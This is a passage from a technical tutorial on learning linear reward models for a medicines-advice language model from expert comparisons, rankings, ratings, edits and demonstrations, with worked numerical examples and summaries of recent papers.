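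Real data contain far more kinds of pair than the model has weights, so an exact match is impossible and a program has to search for the minimum of the loss. At each step, Newton's method divides the gradient of the loss by its curvature and subtracts the result from the weights. Starting from (0, 0), it reaches (1.2, 0.8) after one step, (1.377, 0.971) after two and (1.386, 0.981) after three.

### Fisher information and standard errors

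If the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, the data rule out most other weights. If it is nearly flat, many weights explain the choices almost equally well. The Fisher information measures this. It is the expected curvature of the loss at the true weights, and for the Bradley-Terry model it is

F(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ, with pᵢ = σ(θ·zᵢ)

Here zzᵀ is the table of products of the entries of z. The factor p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when the expert is equally likely to choose either answer, and falls towards zero as the choice becomes predictable. With the estimated weights in place of the true ones, the twenty comparisons give

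F = 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 × [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] = [[4.0, −2.4], [−2.4, 2.4]]

In large samples, the inverse of F approximates the covariance matrix of the estimates:

F⁻¹ = [[0.625, 0.625], [0.625, 1.042]]

The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries, 0.79 for accuracy and 1.02 for length. A rough 95% range for the length weight runs from −1.0 to 3.0, so the builder can't yet tell whether this pharmacist likes or dislikes long answers. Zero is barely plausible for the accuracy weight too. With so few comparisons, these ranges are only approximate. The builder would need about 330 comparisons of the same two kinds to reduce the standard error of the length weight to 0.25.

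The length weight, θ₂, is less certain because only the second row of the table involves length, and that row gives θ₁ − θ₂. Any error in θ₁ therefore carries over into θ₂, which also makes the two errors positively correlated.

The covariance matrix F⁻¹ also gives the uncertainty of any predicted difference in reward, whose variance is zᵀF⁻¹z. For a new pair with z = (1, −1), the standard error is 0.65. For z = (1, 1), where the more accurate answer is also longer, it is 1.71, because the expert has judged no such pair. The builder can therefore use the Fisher information to choose which pairs to show next, as a later section explains.

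### Regularisation

If the expert had picked the more accurate answer in all ten equal-length pairs, the likelihood would keep rising as θ₁ grew, and no finite weight would be best. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give a condition, proved by Ford in 1957, for the model in which each item has its own strength. A finite best fit exists if and only if, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. For a linear reward, no finite best fit exists if some set of weights scores the preferred answer higher in every pair.

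This is normal with embeddings. With 500 comparisons and 2,048 features, there is almost always a set of weights that fits every comparison, even if the expert chose at random.

The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss to discourage large weights. With ten wins out of ten, λ = 1 gives an accuracy weight of 1.63, which predicts that the expert would choose the more accurate answer 84% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the weight is 3.36 and the prediction is 97%. The builder can't tell from the fitted comparisons which λ is better, so λ should be chosen by testing predictions on comparisons left out of the fit. The features should also be on similar scales. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words would make its weight a hundred times smaller, so the penalty would barely affect it.

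The penalty has the same effect as giving each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Benefits of Diversity* that with such a prior the fit always exists and is unique. They also prove a limit on how far a single judgement can move the scores, and this limit tightens as the prior variance shrinks. A heavier penalty therefore makes the reward less sensitive to an accidental click, but also slower to respond to real evidence.

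### A bound on the error

The standard errors above are approximations for large samples. Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee for any number of comparisons, assuming that the expert follows the Bradley-Terry model and that the features are fixed. Let θ̂ be the maximum-likelihood estimate, θ the true weights, and S = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√[(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ(S + λI)(θ̂ − θ)] ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²]

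With λ = 0, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences over the pairs in the data. For the hospital pharmacist's twenty pairs, the estimate from F⁻¹ is about 0.72. The left side measures error only in the directions that the data cover. If no pair differed in length, for example, the length weight could be very wrong without affecting it.

On the right side:

- d/n is the number of features divided by the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.
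- log(1/δ) is the price of confidence. Going from 95% to 99.9% certainty adds only about 4 to d.
- λB² allows for directions with little or no data, where B is the largest length that the list of weights may have. The builder can set λ to zero if the differences span every direction.
- C is a constant that Zhu and colleagues do not specify, so the bound shows how the error scales but not its actual size.
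- γ depends on the range of rewards. The lemma sets it to 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), where L is the largest length of a feature list.

The expression for γ is the factor p(1 − p) from the Fisher information, evaluated at a reward difference of LB. This is meant to cover the most predictable choice possible, but with L and B defined this way, two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB. Zhu and colleagues use 2LB in their later theorem on rankings split into pairs. With either value, γ shrinks exponentially as the range grows. The table shows how many comparisons the bound requires for the same error, relative to the number required at a range of 1.

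| Largest difference in reward | Most predictable choice | γ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 124 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 344,000 |

These figures are far too pessimistic for ordinary data, because the bound is calculated as if every comparison were the most predictable one possible. The Fisher information gives a more realistic estimate because it uses the actual p(1 − p) of each pair. But very predictable choices do limit what we can learn. If the pharmacist always rejects an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, we learn that the answer is worse but hardly anything about how much worse.

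The bound also holds only on average over the pairs in the data. It therefore does not guarantee that the answer with the highest estimated reward is good, and the section on errors in the learned reward shows how that answer can be bad.

### Rankings

An expert who has read four answers can rank all of them with little extra effort. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The expert picks the best answer from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, she picks an answer with probability proportional to e^r:

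P(y₁ over y₂ over … over y_K) = Πⱼ e^r(x, yⱼ) / (e^r(x, yⱼ) + … + e^r(x, y_K))

Answers A, B and C to the lisinopril question had rewards of 1.5, 0 and 2.25. The first pharmacist puts C first with probability 9.49/(9.49 + 4.48 + 1) = 0.63, then A ahead of B with probability 4.48/(4.48 + 1) = 0.82. The ranking C, A, B therefore has probability 0.52. With two answers the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, and when an expert picks only the best answer, the probability is just the first factor. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability and is still convex in θ.

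To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues instead split each ranking into all its pairs and fitted the Bradley-Terry loss to them. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. This lets the builder use ordinary comparison code, but the pairs are not independent. A ranking of nine answers consists of only eight successive choices. If C ranks above A and A ranks above B, the pair of C and B adds no information, but the loss still includes it as a separate observation.

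Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true weights if the expert follows the Plackett-Luce model. Their bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K⁴ inside the square root, which they attribute to a loose analysis. They also compare the variances exactly for large samples, and the full likelihood has the smaller one. In their simulations, they used three random features, rankings of four and nine answers, and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimates improved with more data. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was wider with nine answers than with four.

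If a builder splits rankings anyway, the standard errors from the logistic regression are unreliable, because they are calculated as if the 36 pairs were independent. Zhu and colleagues' variance formula avoids this by summing the gradients within each ranking and then measuring how much the sums vary between rankings.

The advantage of the full likelihood depends on the Plackett-Luce model being right. Under this model, the odds between two answers don't depend on what else is in the set, an assumption that Fang and colleagues note critics consider too restrictive. If the system produces a near-copy of answer C, Plackett-Luce lowers the chance that A comes first from 30% to 18%, because A now has two strong rivals. But if the pharmacist regards the two as the same answer, A's chance should hardly change. This problem can easily arise because language models often give several very similar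 answers to one query.

Very long rankings also tire people. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to have people rank no more than seven options at a time, while Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank up to nine.

### Ratings

If the expert gives each answer a mark s, the builder can fit the weights by ordinary linear regression, minimising

Σᵢ (sᵢ − θ₀ − θ·φ(xᵢ, yᵢ))²

This regression uses the features themselves rather than their differences, so it can estimate the effect of features that describe only the query. It also gives the reward an absolute level, which the health service needs if it wants to set a threshold for sending answers out.

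Anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison, but not the reverse. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that this makes ratings more informative only if ratings and comparisons have the same kind of noise, and reports experiments with people in which the noise differed.

The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1.28 to each answer's reward and picking the answer with the higher total. If the expert's ratings had the same noise, the difference between two ratings would estimate the difference in reward with a variance of 2 × 1.28² = 3.3. One comparison of two nearly equal answers has a Fisher information of 0.25, which corresponds to a variance of 4. Ratings are therefore slightly more precise at equal noise, as expected, but comparisons are more precise if the standard deviation of the ratings' noise is more than about 10%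 higher.

When answers are far apart in reward, ratings remain more informative than comparisons at much higher noise levels. If the expert would choose the better answer 98% of the time, one comparison estimates the gap in reward with a variance of about 50, so even very noisy ratings estimate it more precisely. This assumes that the noise is the same across the whole scale and that the expert's ratings rise linearly with the reward. Both assumptions are doubtful if most answers get four out of five.

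*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion from data on human judgements, where comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough. Fageot and colleagues report that most published studies favour comparisons and know of only one, by Wang and Shah, that argues the opposite. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) points out that work favouring ratings assumes a continuous scale. It studies ratings with a few levels, where each person has unknown thresholds between levels, and shows that ranking items then takes more ratings than comparisons, even without noise. For example, if an expert gives two answers four out of five, repeating the ratings doesn't show which answer is better.

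Ratings are still quick to give, and many organisations already have them in large numbers. Fageot and colleagues therefore fit ratings and comparisons together, with one set of weights. They treat a rating as a comparison between the answer and an imaginary one whose score, θ₀, the fit also estimates. A favourable rating is evidence that the answer's score is above θ₀. The same method accepts graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "much better". They find that, for a fixed budget, a mixture can beat either ratings or comparisons alone if the order of the best items matters most and the system concentrates comparisons on those items. The system can use ratings to find the promising answers quickly, then comparisons to rank them.

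*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds a coarser kind of rating, in which some answers are labelled good, normal or bad. Its reward model predicts a probability for each mark on a fixed scale, and training shifts probability towards the part of the scale that matches the label. Adding the labels raised the largest model's average score over four benchmarks and slightly lowered the averages of the three smaller models, in each case by less than one point. But these benchmarks mainly test whether a model ranks answers correctly, so they would not show an improvement in the absolute scores it gives them.

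### Checking the Bradley-Terry assumption

The builder can test whether the Bradley-Terry model fits an expert's choices. In the model, the odds of each choice are e raised to the difference in reward, so the odds of choosing C over B equal the odds of choosing C over A times the odds of choosing A over B. For example, if the first pharmacist chooses C over A 68% of the time and A over B 82% of the time, the model predicts that she will choose C over B about 90% of the time. The builder can show her all three pairs repeatedly, or collect many triples of a similar kind, and compare the observed rates with the predicted ones.

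Her preferences might even form a cycle, in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen if she attends to different qualities in different pairs, and no set of scores can reproduce it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that in such cases the fit finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the expert's real ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) averaged over the pairs in the data.

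The result therefore depends on how often the builder collected each pair. Suppose the expert follows the cycle above, making each choice with 70% probability. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, all three answers get the same score. If A and B appear together four times as often as each of the other pairs, A scores 0.55 more than B, with C halfway between. The expert prefers C to A 70% of the time, but the fitted reward ranks A above C, and more data in the same proportions would not change that ranking.

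Comparisons can also fit the model well without yielding a good reward. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds automatically if the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources. The score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred source is than the rejected source to produce the answer. If the preferred answers come from pharmacists and the rejected ones from a weak language model, the reward may only reflect whether an answer is written in a pharmacist's style.

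### Whether order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that fitting a reward model may not require the Bradley-Terry model. To pick the best of several answers, a reward only has to put them in the right order, a property they call order consistency, so any increasing function of the true reward would do. They assume only that the expert is more likely to choose correctly when the gap in true reward between two answers is larger. They prove that a model that agrees with nearly all of the expert's choices must then order nearly all pairs correctly.

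This suggests a simpler method, which is to split each pair into its two answers, label the preferred answer 1 and the rejected answer 0, and train any classifier to predict the label from φ(x, y). The reward is the classifier's log-odds that the label is 1.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with classification in over 12,000 runs, using embeddings of answers from six language models to the queries in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They used existing reward models in place of experts, with 5% to 38% of the labels wrong. They then used each fitted reward to pick the best of 500 answers to each new query, and scored the pick with the reward model that had replaced the expert. Classification did better overall and at every quantity of data tested, from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Its performance also dropped less as the share of wrong labels rose, but Bradley-Terry did better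 when that share was below about 10%.

These classifiers were neural networks and boosted decision trees. With a linear reward, the method can rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose all pairs have answers of equal length. Half the pairs answer an easy query and score 5 and 4 points for accuracy, and the other half answer a hard query and score 2 and 1. The hospital pharmacist prefers the more accurate answer 80% of the time in both cases. A Bradley-Terry fit gives accuracy its correct weight of 1.39. The classifier is fitted to data in which answers with 4 points usually lose and answers with 2 points usually win, so its best linear fit gives accuracy a weight of only 0.24.

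The weight on length may not be affected in the same way. Suppose the answers in the other pairs all score 3 points for accuracy, with one answer of 100 words and one of 200 in each pair, while all the equal-length answers have 150 words. The classifier then gives length a weight of 1.96, twice the correct figure. It would rank a longer answer above one that is a point more accurate and a hundred words shorter, although the pharmacist prefers the shorter one 60% of the time. The builder can prevent this by subtracting the average features of each pair from both answers before training. But the classifier then gives the Bradley-Terry weights multiplied by two, so it has no advantage over fitting the Bradley-Terry model directly.

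Which of two answers is better is easier to learn than how much better it is, because a few predictable choices settle the order. This may be why Pukdee and colleagues find that large margins between answers make a reward easier to learn, while Zhu and colleagues' bound gets worse as the range of rewards grows. But the order is enough only if the builder uses the reward to pick the best answer from a list. RLHF balances the reward against a penalty for departing from the reference policy, so doubling every score changes the policy without changing the order of the answers' scores. For a linear reward fitted to a few hundred careful comparisons, Bradley-Terry with a ridge penalty is therefore the better choice.

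## Fitting the reward to answers that experts write

The pharmacist may have hundreds of answers on file that she wrote for patients before anyone planned a reward model. Inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour, such as these answers, is called inverse reinforcement learning. The file contains no rejected answers, so the builder has no features to subtract from those of the answers she wrote. The builder has to get alternatives from somewhere else, and the choice affects the weights.

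### What one answer leaves open

Suppose a query has three possible answers and the builder records two features of each: whether it warns about the patient's medicines, and how many hundreds of words longer it is than a standard short reply. The short reply without a warning is (0, 0), a reply of the same length with a warning is (1, 0), and a reply 200 words longer without a warning is (0, 2). The pharmacist writes the short reply with a warning, (1, 0).

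If she always writes the best answer, (1, 0) must score at least as high as the other two, so θ₁ ≥ 0 and θ₁ ≥ 2θ₂. Her real weights on these features, (2, −0.5), satisfy both conditions, but so do weights of (1, 0.4), which reward length. About a third of all directions for θ are still possible. Demonstrations on other queries would narrow the range, but weights of zero would still fit any set of demonstrations. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, credit Ng and Russell with observing that the problem has no unique solution.

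The builder can look for a policy that does well under every reward the expert might have. To estimate the reward itself, the builder must make an assumption about how often the expert writes an answer that is not the best.

### Matching the expert's average features

To find a policy that does well under every possible θ, Abbeel and Ng match the expert's average features. Let μ(π) be the average of φ(x, y) over the answers that policy π gives, and μ_E the average over the pharmacist's own answers. Because the reward is linear, the average reward of a policy is θ·μ(π). If θ has length at most B, and the two averages are within ε of each other, then

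θ·μ_E − θ·μ(π) = θ·(μ_E − μ(π))

≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ Bε

The second line is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The policy therefore earns at least her average reward minus Bε, whatever her weights are.

The builder knows μ_E only from a sample. With three features between 0 and 1 and 100 demonstrations, each average has a standard error of at most 0.05, so the typical error in the whole list of averages is at most about 0.09. For weights of length 2.3, like the first pharmacist's, an error of that size can lower the reward by about 0.2 points.

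Zahavy and colleagues set out Abbeel and Ng's simpler algorithm, the projection method, as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its average features, μ.
2. Set w = μ_E − μ, the direction from the current policy to the expert.
3. Find the policy that scores highest under the reward w·φ.
4. Mix it with the current policy in the proportion that brings the average features closest to μ_E, and return to step 2.

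Suppose that for some kind of query the file contains (1, 0) and (0, 2) equally often, so that μ_E = (0.5, 1). Starting from the short reply, w is (0.5, 1), and the best answer under w is (0, 2). Mixing the two equally gives average features of (0, 1). Now w is (0.5, 0) and the best answer is (1, 0). Giving that answer a quarter of the weight in the mixture moves the average to (0.25, 0.75), so the next w is (0.25, 0.25). The weight on length has gone from 1 to 0 to 0.25. These weights only show where the current policy still differs from the expert, and they shrink to zero as the policy approaches the expert's behavior, so a builder who wants a reward model can't simply keep the last w.

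Each round also requires a new policy. In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the number of rounds grows roughly as d/ε². Zahavy and colleagues show that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is a case of the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for minimising a convex function. They add steps that remove weight from unhelpful policies, and prove that the number of rounds then grows only as log(1/ε). Reducing the number of rounds matters much more if step 3 means training a language model than if it means picking from a stored list of candidate answers.

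Feature matching also copies any curt answers that the pharmacist wrote with a queue at the counter.

### The maximum-entropy model

To estimate a reward, the builder can assume that the pharmacist usually writes good answers and sometimes worse ones, with probabilities that depend on the reward:

P(y given x) = e^(θ·φ(x, y)) / Σ_y′ e^(θ·φ(x, y′))

The sum runs over every possible answer y′. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced this model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Its likelihood is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce likelihood when the set contains all possible answers. Zero weights no longer fit whatever the expert writes, because they predict that she writes all answers equally often.

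For one demonstration, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

φ(x, y) − Σ_y′ P(y′ given x) φ(x, y′)

or her features minus the features that the model expects. Without a penalty on the weights, the fit is complete when the two agree on average, so this is feature matching again. Among all the policies that match her features, the fitted one has the largest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability as evenly as the match allows.

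With θ = (0, 0), the three answers have probability 1/3 each and the expected features are (1/3, 2/3). The pharmacist's answer has features (1, 0), so the gradient of the likelihood is (1, 0) − (1/3, 2/3) = (2/3, −2/3). The builder wants to increase the likelihood, so a step of size 1 adds this gradient to θ, which becomes (2/3, −2/3).

| Answer | Score after the step | Probability before | Probability after |
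|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): short, no warning | 0 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| (1, 0): short, with a warning | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| (0, 2): long, no warning | −1.33 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The length weight is now negative because her answer was shorter than the average alternative. If the list had contained ten different long replies instead of one, the expected features would have been (0.08, 1.67) and the first step would have moved the length weight to −1.67, even though her answer was the same. The fitted weights therefore depend on the builder's list of alternatives as well as on the expert's answer.

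With only this demonstration, the weights would keep growing without limit, as they do with ten wins out of ten in comparisons, so the fit needs a ridge penalty. With more demonstrations, her weaker answers determine the size of the weights. Suppose that on 100 such queries she writes (1, 0) 84 times, (0, 0) 12 times and (0, 2) 4 times, which is close to what her real weights predict. The fit gives θ₁ = ln(84/12) = 1.95 and θ₂ = ½ ln(4/12) = −0.55. These estimates are close to her real weights because the model correctly describes why she sometimes writes weaker answers. If she left out the warning 12 times because of the queue, the fit would still lower θ₁, as if she valued warnings less.

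As with comparisons, a term c(x) that depends only on the query cancels, so demonstrations can't provide a threshold for sending answers out automatically.

### When there are too many answers to list

There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so no program can compute the sum in the model directly. Zhu and colleagues explain that Ziebart's method avoids listing every path by calculating the expected number of visits to each state under the model. This helps on a road map, where many routes share a junction. In text, however, the state is everything written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. The builder therefore has to estimate the expected features from a sample of answers, for example answers generated by a policy trained on the current reward.

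Zhu and colleagues also prove an error bound for this model. With |A| possible answers and n demonstrations, it reads

√[(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ(S + λI)(θ̂ − θ)] ≤ C √[|A|²(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²]

Here S is the average of zzᵀ over all pairs of possible answers, and γ = e^(−4LB)/2. The main change from the bound for comparisons is the factor |A|². This factor multiplies the required number of demonstrations by nine when there are three possible answers, and it makes the bound useless when there are 10⁴⁷⁰.

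The proof depends on the curvature of the loss and the noise in its gradient. The curvature weights each pair of answers by the product of their probabilities. Every answer has a probability of at least e^(−2LB)/|A|, so each product is at least e^(−4LB)/|A|². S also divides by |A|², so the number of answers cancels when the proof compares the curvature with S. It does not cancel in the bound on the noise. There, the proof writes the gradient as a sum of differences between the expert's answer and all the others, and compares that sum with S, which is an average over |A|² pairs. Allowing for the worst direction adds the full factor of |A|² to the result.

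Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each demonstration into comparisons with the other answers could improve this dependence. The dependence disappears in large samples, where the curvature equals the variance of the gradient (both are the Fisher information) and the error is at most of order √(d/(γn)) for any number of answers. So having many possible answers mainly makes the sum harder to compute, and does not by itself mean that the pharmacist has to write more.

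### Correcting the system's answer

The pharmacist can also provide the missing alternative herself by editing a draft. Shivaswamy and Joachims called this coactive learning in 2012. The system shows the answer y that scores highest under its current weights, the expert changes it into a better answer y′, and the system updates

θ ← θ + φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y)

The edited answer only has to be an improvement, and may still be far from the best.

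With the same three answers and zero initial weights, all the scores are tied, and the system happens to show (0, 2). The pharmacist cuts the padding, which gives (0, 0), so θ becomes (0, −2). The two short answers now tie for the highest score, and the system shows (0, 0). She adds a warning, which gives (1, 0), so θ becomes (1, −2). The system now shows (1, 0) and ranks all three answers in her order, although she never wrote an answer from scratch.

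To prove the guarantee, let θ* be her true weights and L the largest length of a feature list. The system showed the answer with the highest score, so the edit can't score higher under the current weights. Each update therefore adds at most 4L² to the squared length of θ, and after T rounds θ is no longer than 2L√T. The total improvement in true reward from her edits is θ*·θ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this total is at most 2L‖θ*‖√T, so the average improvement per edit is at most 2L‖θ*‖/√T. If each edit closes at least a share α of the gap between the draft and the best answer, the average gap is at most 2L‖θ*‖/(α√T), a bound that halves when the number of corrections quadruples.

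Every correction an expert makes is also a comparison between the draft and her corrected answer, so the builder can add it to the logistic regression. The comparison is often informative because the two answers differ only in what she changed. But she corrects only the faults she notices. If she misses a plausible but wrong dose in a draft and edits only the next sentence, her correction gives the system no evidence about the dose.

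### A simple reward or a simple expert

Developers usually train a language model on demonstrations by directly raising the probability of the expert's answers. This method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is a form of maximum likelihood. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) question the assumption behind it in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*.

The usual theory assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a limited class Π, so that a learner can work out how she writes from enough examples. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the reward belongs to a limited class R. A pharmacist may apply a fairly simple rule for which answers are acceptable, but her choice among the thousands of acceptable wordings may follow no simple rule. The service only needs one acceptable answer per patient. Joshi and colleagues therefore judge a policy by comparing its average reward with hers, whether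 or not its answers resemble hers.

If the expert is always correct, assuming that the reward belongs to a small class is weaker than assuming that the expert's policy does. For each policy in a class of N, we can define a reward that counts every answer the policy might write as correct, which gives at most N rewards. But even a single reward can be compatible with infinitely many policies, because if it accepts two answers to a query, a policy can divide the probability between them in any way.

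Maximum likelihood can then go wrong even with two candidate rewards. Suppose each query has two possible replies, "ask us first" and "go ahead". The first reward, which is the true one, accepts only "ask us first", and the second accepts both replies. The pharmacist therefore always writes "ask us first". A policy could write "ask us first" for every query in her file and "go ahead" for every other query. The second reward accepts all these replies, and the policy gives her answers a probability of 1, so no other policy has a higher likelihood. But if nearly all new queries differ from those in the file, the policy is wrong on nearly all of them.

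This policy is odd, and a language model would probably generalise better from the file. The builder could exclude such policies by assuming that the expert picks uniformly among the acceptable answers. Under that assumption, if two rewards both accept every demonstration, the stricter one has the higher likelihood. But Joshi and colleagues prove that the uniform assumption can fail just as badly. For example, suppose the true reward accepts 11 of 20 possible answers, a rival accepts 10, and the expert always writes the only answer that both accept. The rival gives each demonstration a probability of 1/10, and the true reward gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the rival, whose policy is right 10% of the time however many demonstrations the expert writes.

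Their own algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate reward, starting at 1. For each query in turn it does the following:

1. It outputs the answer with the most weight behind it, adding up the weights of all the rewards that accept it.
2. It looks at the expert's answer and sets the weight of every reward that rejects it to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every reward that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the algorithm's.

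The algorithm gets no feedback on whether its own answer was correct. In both examples above, it answers correctly from the first query because the answer that both rewards accept has the most weight.

The doubling limits the number of mistakes. The algorithm's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the expert's, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds, and the total never rises above its starting value of |R|. Every mistake doubles the weight of the true reward, so after M mistakes that weight is 2^M. It can't exceed the total, so M is at most log₂|R|. With 1,000 candidate rewards, the algorithm makes at most nine mistakes, while a simple majority vote among the rewards that fit the data so far can make 499 mistakes.

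The system runs through the file once and keeps the policy from every step. For each new query, it picks one of these policies at random to give the answer. The table shows how the shortfall from the expert's average reward shrinks as the number of demonstrations, m, grows, if the expert is always correct. It omits constants and the confidence level.

| Method | Limited class of experts | Limited class of rewards |
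|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | log\|Π\|/m | may not shrink |
| Joshi and colleagues | log\|Π\|/m | log\|R\|/m |

If the expert is sometimes wrong, the algorithm changes the weights more gently, so that one bad answer does not eliminate the true reward. The shortfall then has an extra term of √(Δ log|R|/m), where Δ is the gap between her average reward and the best possible. Joshi and colleagues compare this algorithm with one that Syed and Schapire published in 2007 for linear rewards. That algorithm also updates weights by multiplying them, but its shortfall is √(log|R|/m) even when the expert is perfect. The two settings are closely related, because we can treat the output of each candidate reward as a feature.

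These rates don't depend on the number of answers, but their constants are large. For a reward with three weights stored as 32-bit numbers, the bound requires more than 10,000 demonstrations to get within 0.1 of a perfect expert, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because a direct implementation has to update every candidate reward after every demonstration, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of features. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models as an open problem, along with a sharper theory for continuous classes such as linear rewards.

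The algorithm also produces a policy but no reward model. It uses its weights to hedge between rewards that remain possible, and Joshi and colleagues think that recovering a good reward from demonstrations alone may be impossible. The maximum-entropy model avoids this problem only by assuming how the expert's mistakes depend on the reward.

### Returning several answers

Joshi and colleagues extend their method to a system that returns k answers to each query and receives the reward of the best one. The expert still writes only one answer per query. If she is always correct, the limit on mistakes falls from log₂|R| to logₖ₊₁|R|. With a million candidate rewards, the limit is 19 mistakes when the system returns one answer and 9 when it returns three.

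The gain is larger if the expert is sometimes wrong. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers, only one of them right, and an expert who writes the right one with probability ½ + 2ε. A system that returns both answers needs no demonstrations, but a system that returns one has to learn which answer the expert writes more often, which takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. With ε = 0.01, the expert is right 52% of the time, and the system that returns one answer needs thousands of demonstrations to identify the right answer reliably.

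Chakraborty and Ma prove that this holds more widely. For any k of at least 2, and for an expert of any quality, the number of demonstrations required is of the order of

(1/ε) × (log|R|/log k + log(1/δ))

Going from one answer to two therefore replaces 1/ε² with 1/ε, and further answers reduce only the log|R| term. A stricter test requires one policy to match the expert under every reward in the class at once. The improvement to 1/ε still holds under this test, but the division by log k can disappear.

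Someone still has to pick the best of the k answers, because a patient who receives both "ask us first" and "go ahead" is no better off. The result is more useful when the system drafts two replies and a pharmacist chooses between them. Each choice also gives the builder a comparison.

### Learning rewards for language models from demonstrations

Since 2025, several groups have tried to learn a reward for language models from the demonstrations that developers normally use for SFT. These demonstrations don't include alternative answers, so most of this work takes them from the model itself. This is easy with text, because the model can generate as many answers as needed.

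*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) comes closest to the linear reward for the medicines system. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by a small set of features of the whole response and trains a small classifier to distinguish the expert's answers from the policy's. The classifier then provides the reward. With a linear classifier and the three answers above, the first training step would move the weights in the direction (2/3, −2/3). This is the same direction as in the maximum-entropy model, because both methods start from the difference between the expert's average features and the policy's.

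Wiliński and colleagues used the reward to pick the best of several answers from an unchanged model, and also to train the policy while the classifier kept learning. They report improvements for a base model without SFT and for a model that had already undergone SFT. The second result is more interesting for a builder because it suggests that SFT had not used everything in the demonstrations. They also trained a single policy to adapt its answers to different audiences. The medicines service could use this approach to write differently for patients and doctors.

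A classifier of this kind learns whatever separates the two sources of answers. If the pharmacist always signs off with the clinic's name and a feature records it, the sign-off will earn a high reward. Comparisons between pharmacists' answers and a weak model's may teach only style for the same reason. Using a few meaningful features reduces this risk, because the builder can leave out the sign-off feature and read the remaining weights. The reward also changes during training. Once the policy's answers have the same features as the expert's, a linear classifier can no longer separate them and its weights go to zero, like w in the projection method. To reuse the reward later, the builder should save a version from before that point.

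Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, extract a reward from the SFT model itself. They prove that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method that infers a reward by estimating the long-run value of each action. The fine-tuned model therefore already contains a reward for every token, which they recover by measuring it relative to a baseline. Unlike a single score for the whole answer, a reward for each token can show which part of an answer is at fault. They then train the models further on this reward and report that the resulting models consistently outperform the original SFT models on instruction-following tests.

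Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to written reasoning. A model trained by SFT has seen only the expert's steps, so it can go wrong after a step the expert would never have taken. Their method infers a reward for the reasoning steps instead of copying them. *RLSR* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning with a reward derived from supervised data outperforms SFT in following instructions, and *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) aims to align language models using only demonstrations.

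These results make it likely that a reward learned from demonstrations can improve on SFT. They are weaker evidence that the reward captures what the expert values, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which SFT does not, and this could help even with a rough reward. The builder of the medicines system can test the reward more directly by asking the pharmacist for a hundred comparisons and counting how many of them it predicts. If it predicts most of them, its weights are a good starting point for the logistic regression, where the ridge penalty can pull θ towards those weights instead of towards zero. Her comparisons then only have to correct what the demonstrations got wrong.

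## Choosing which queries to put to experts

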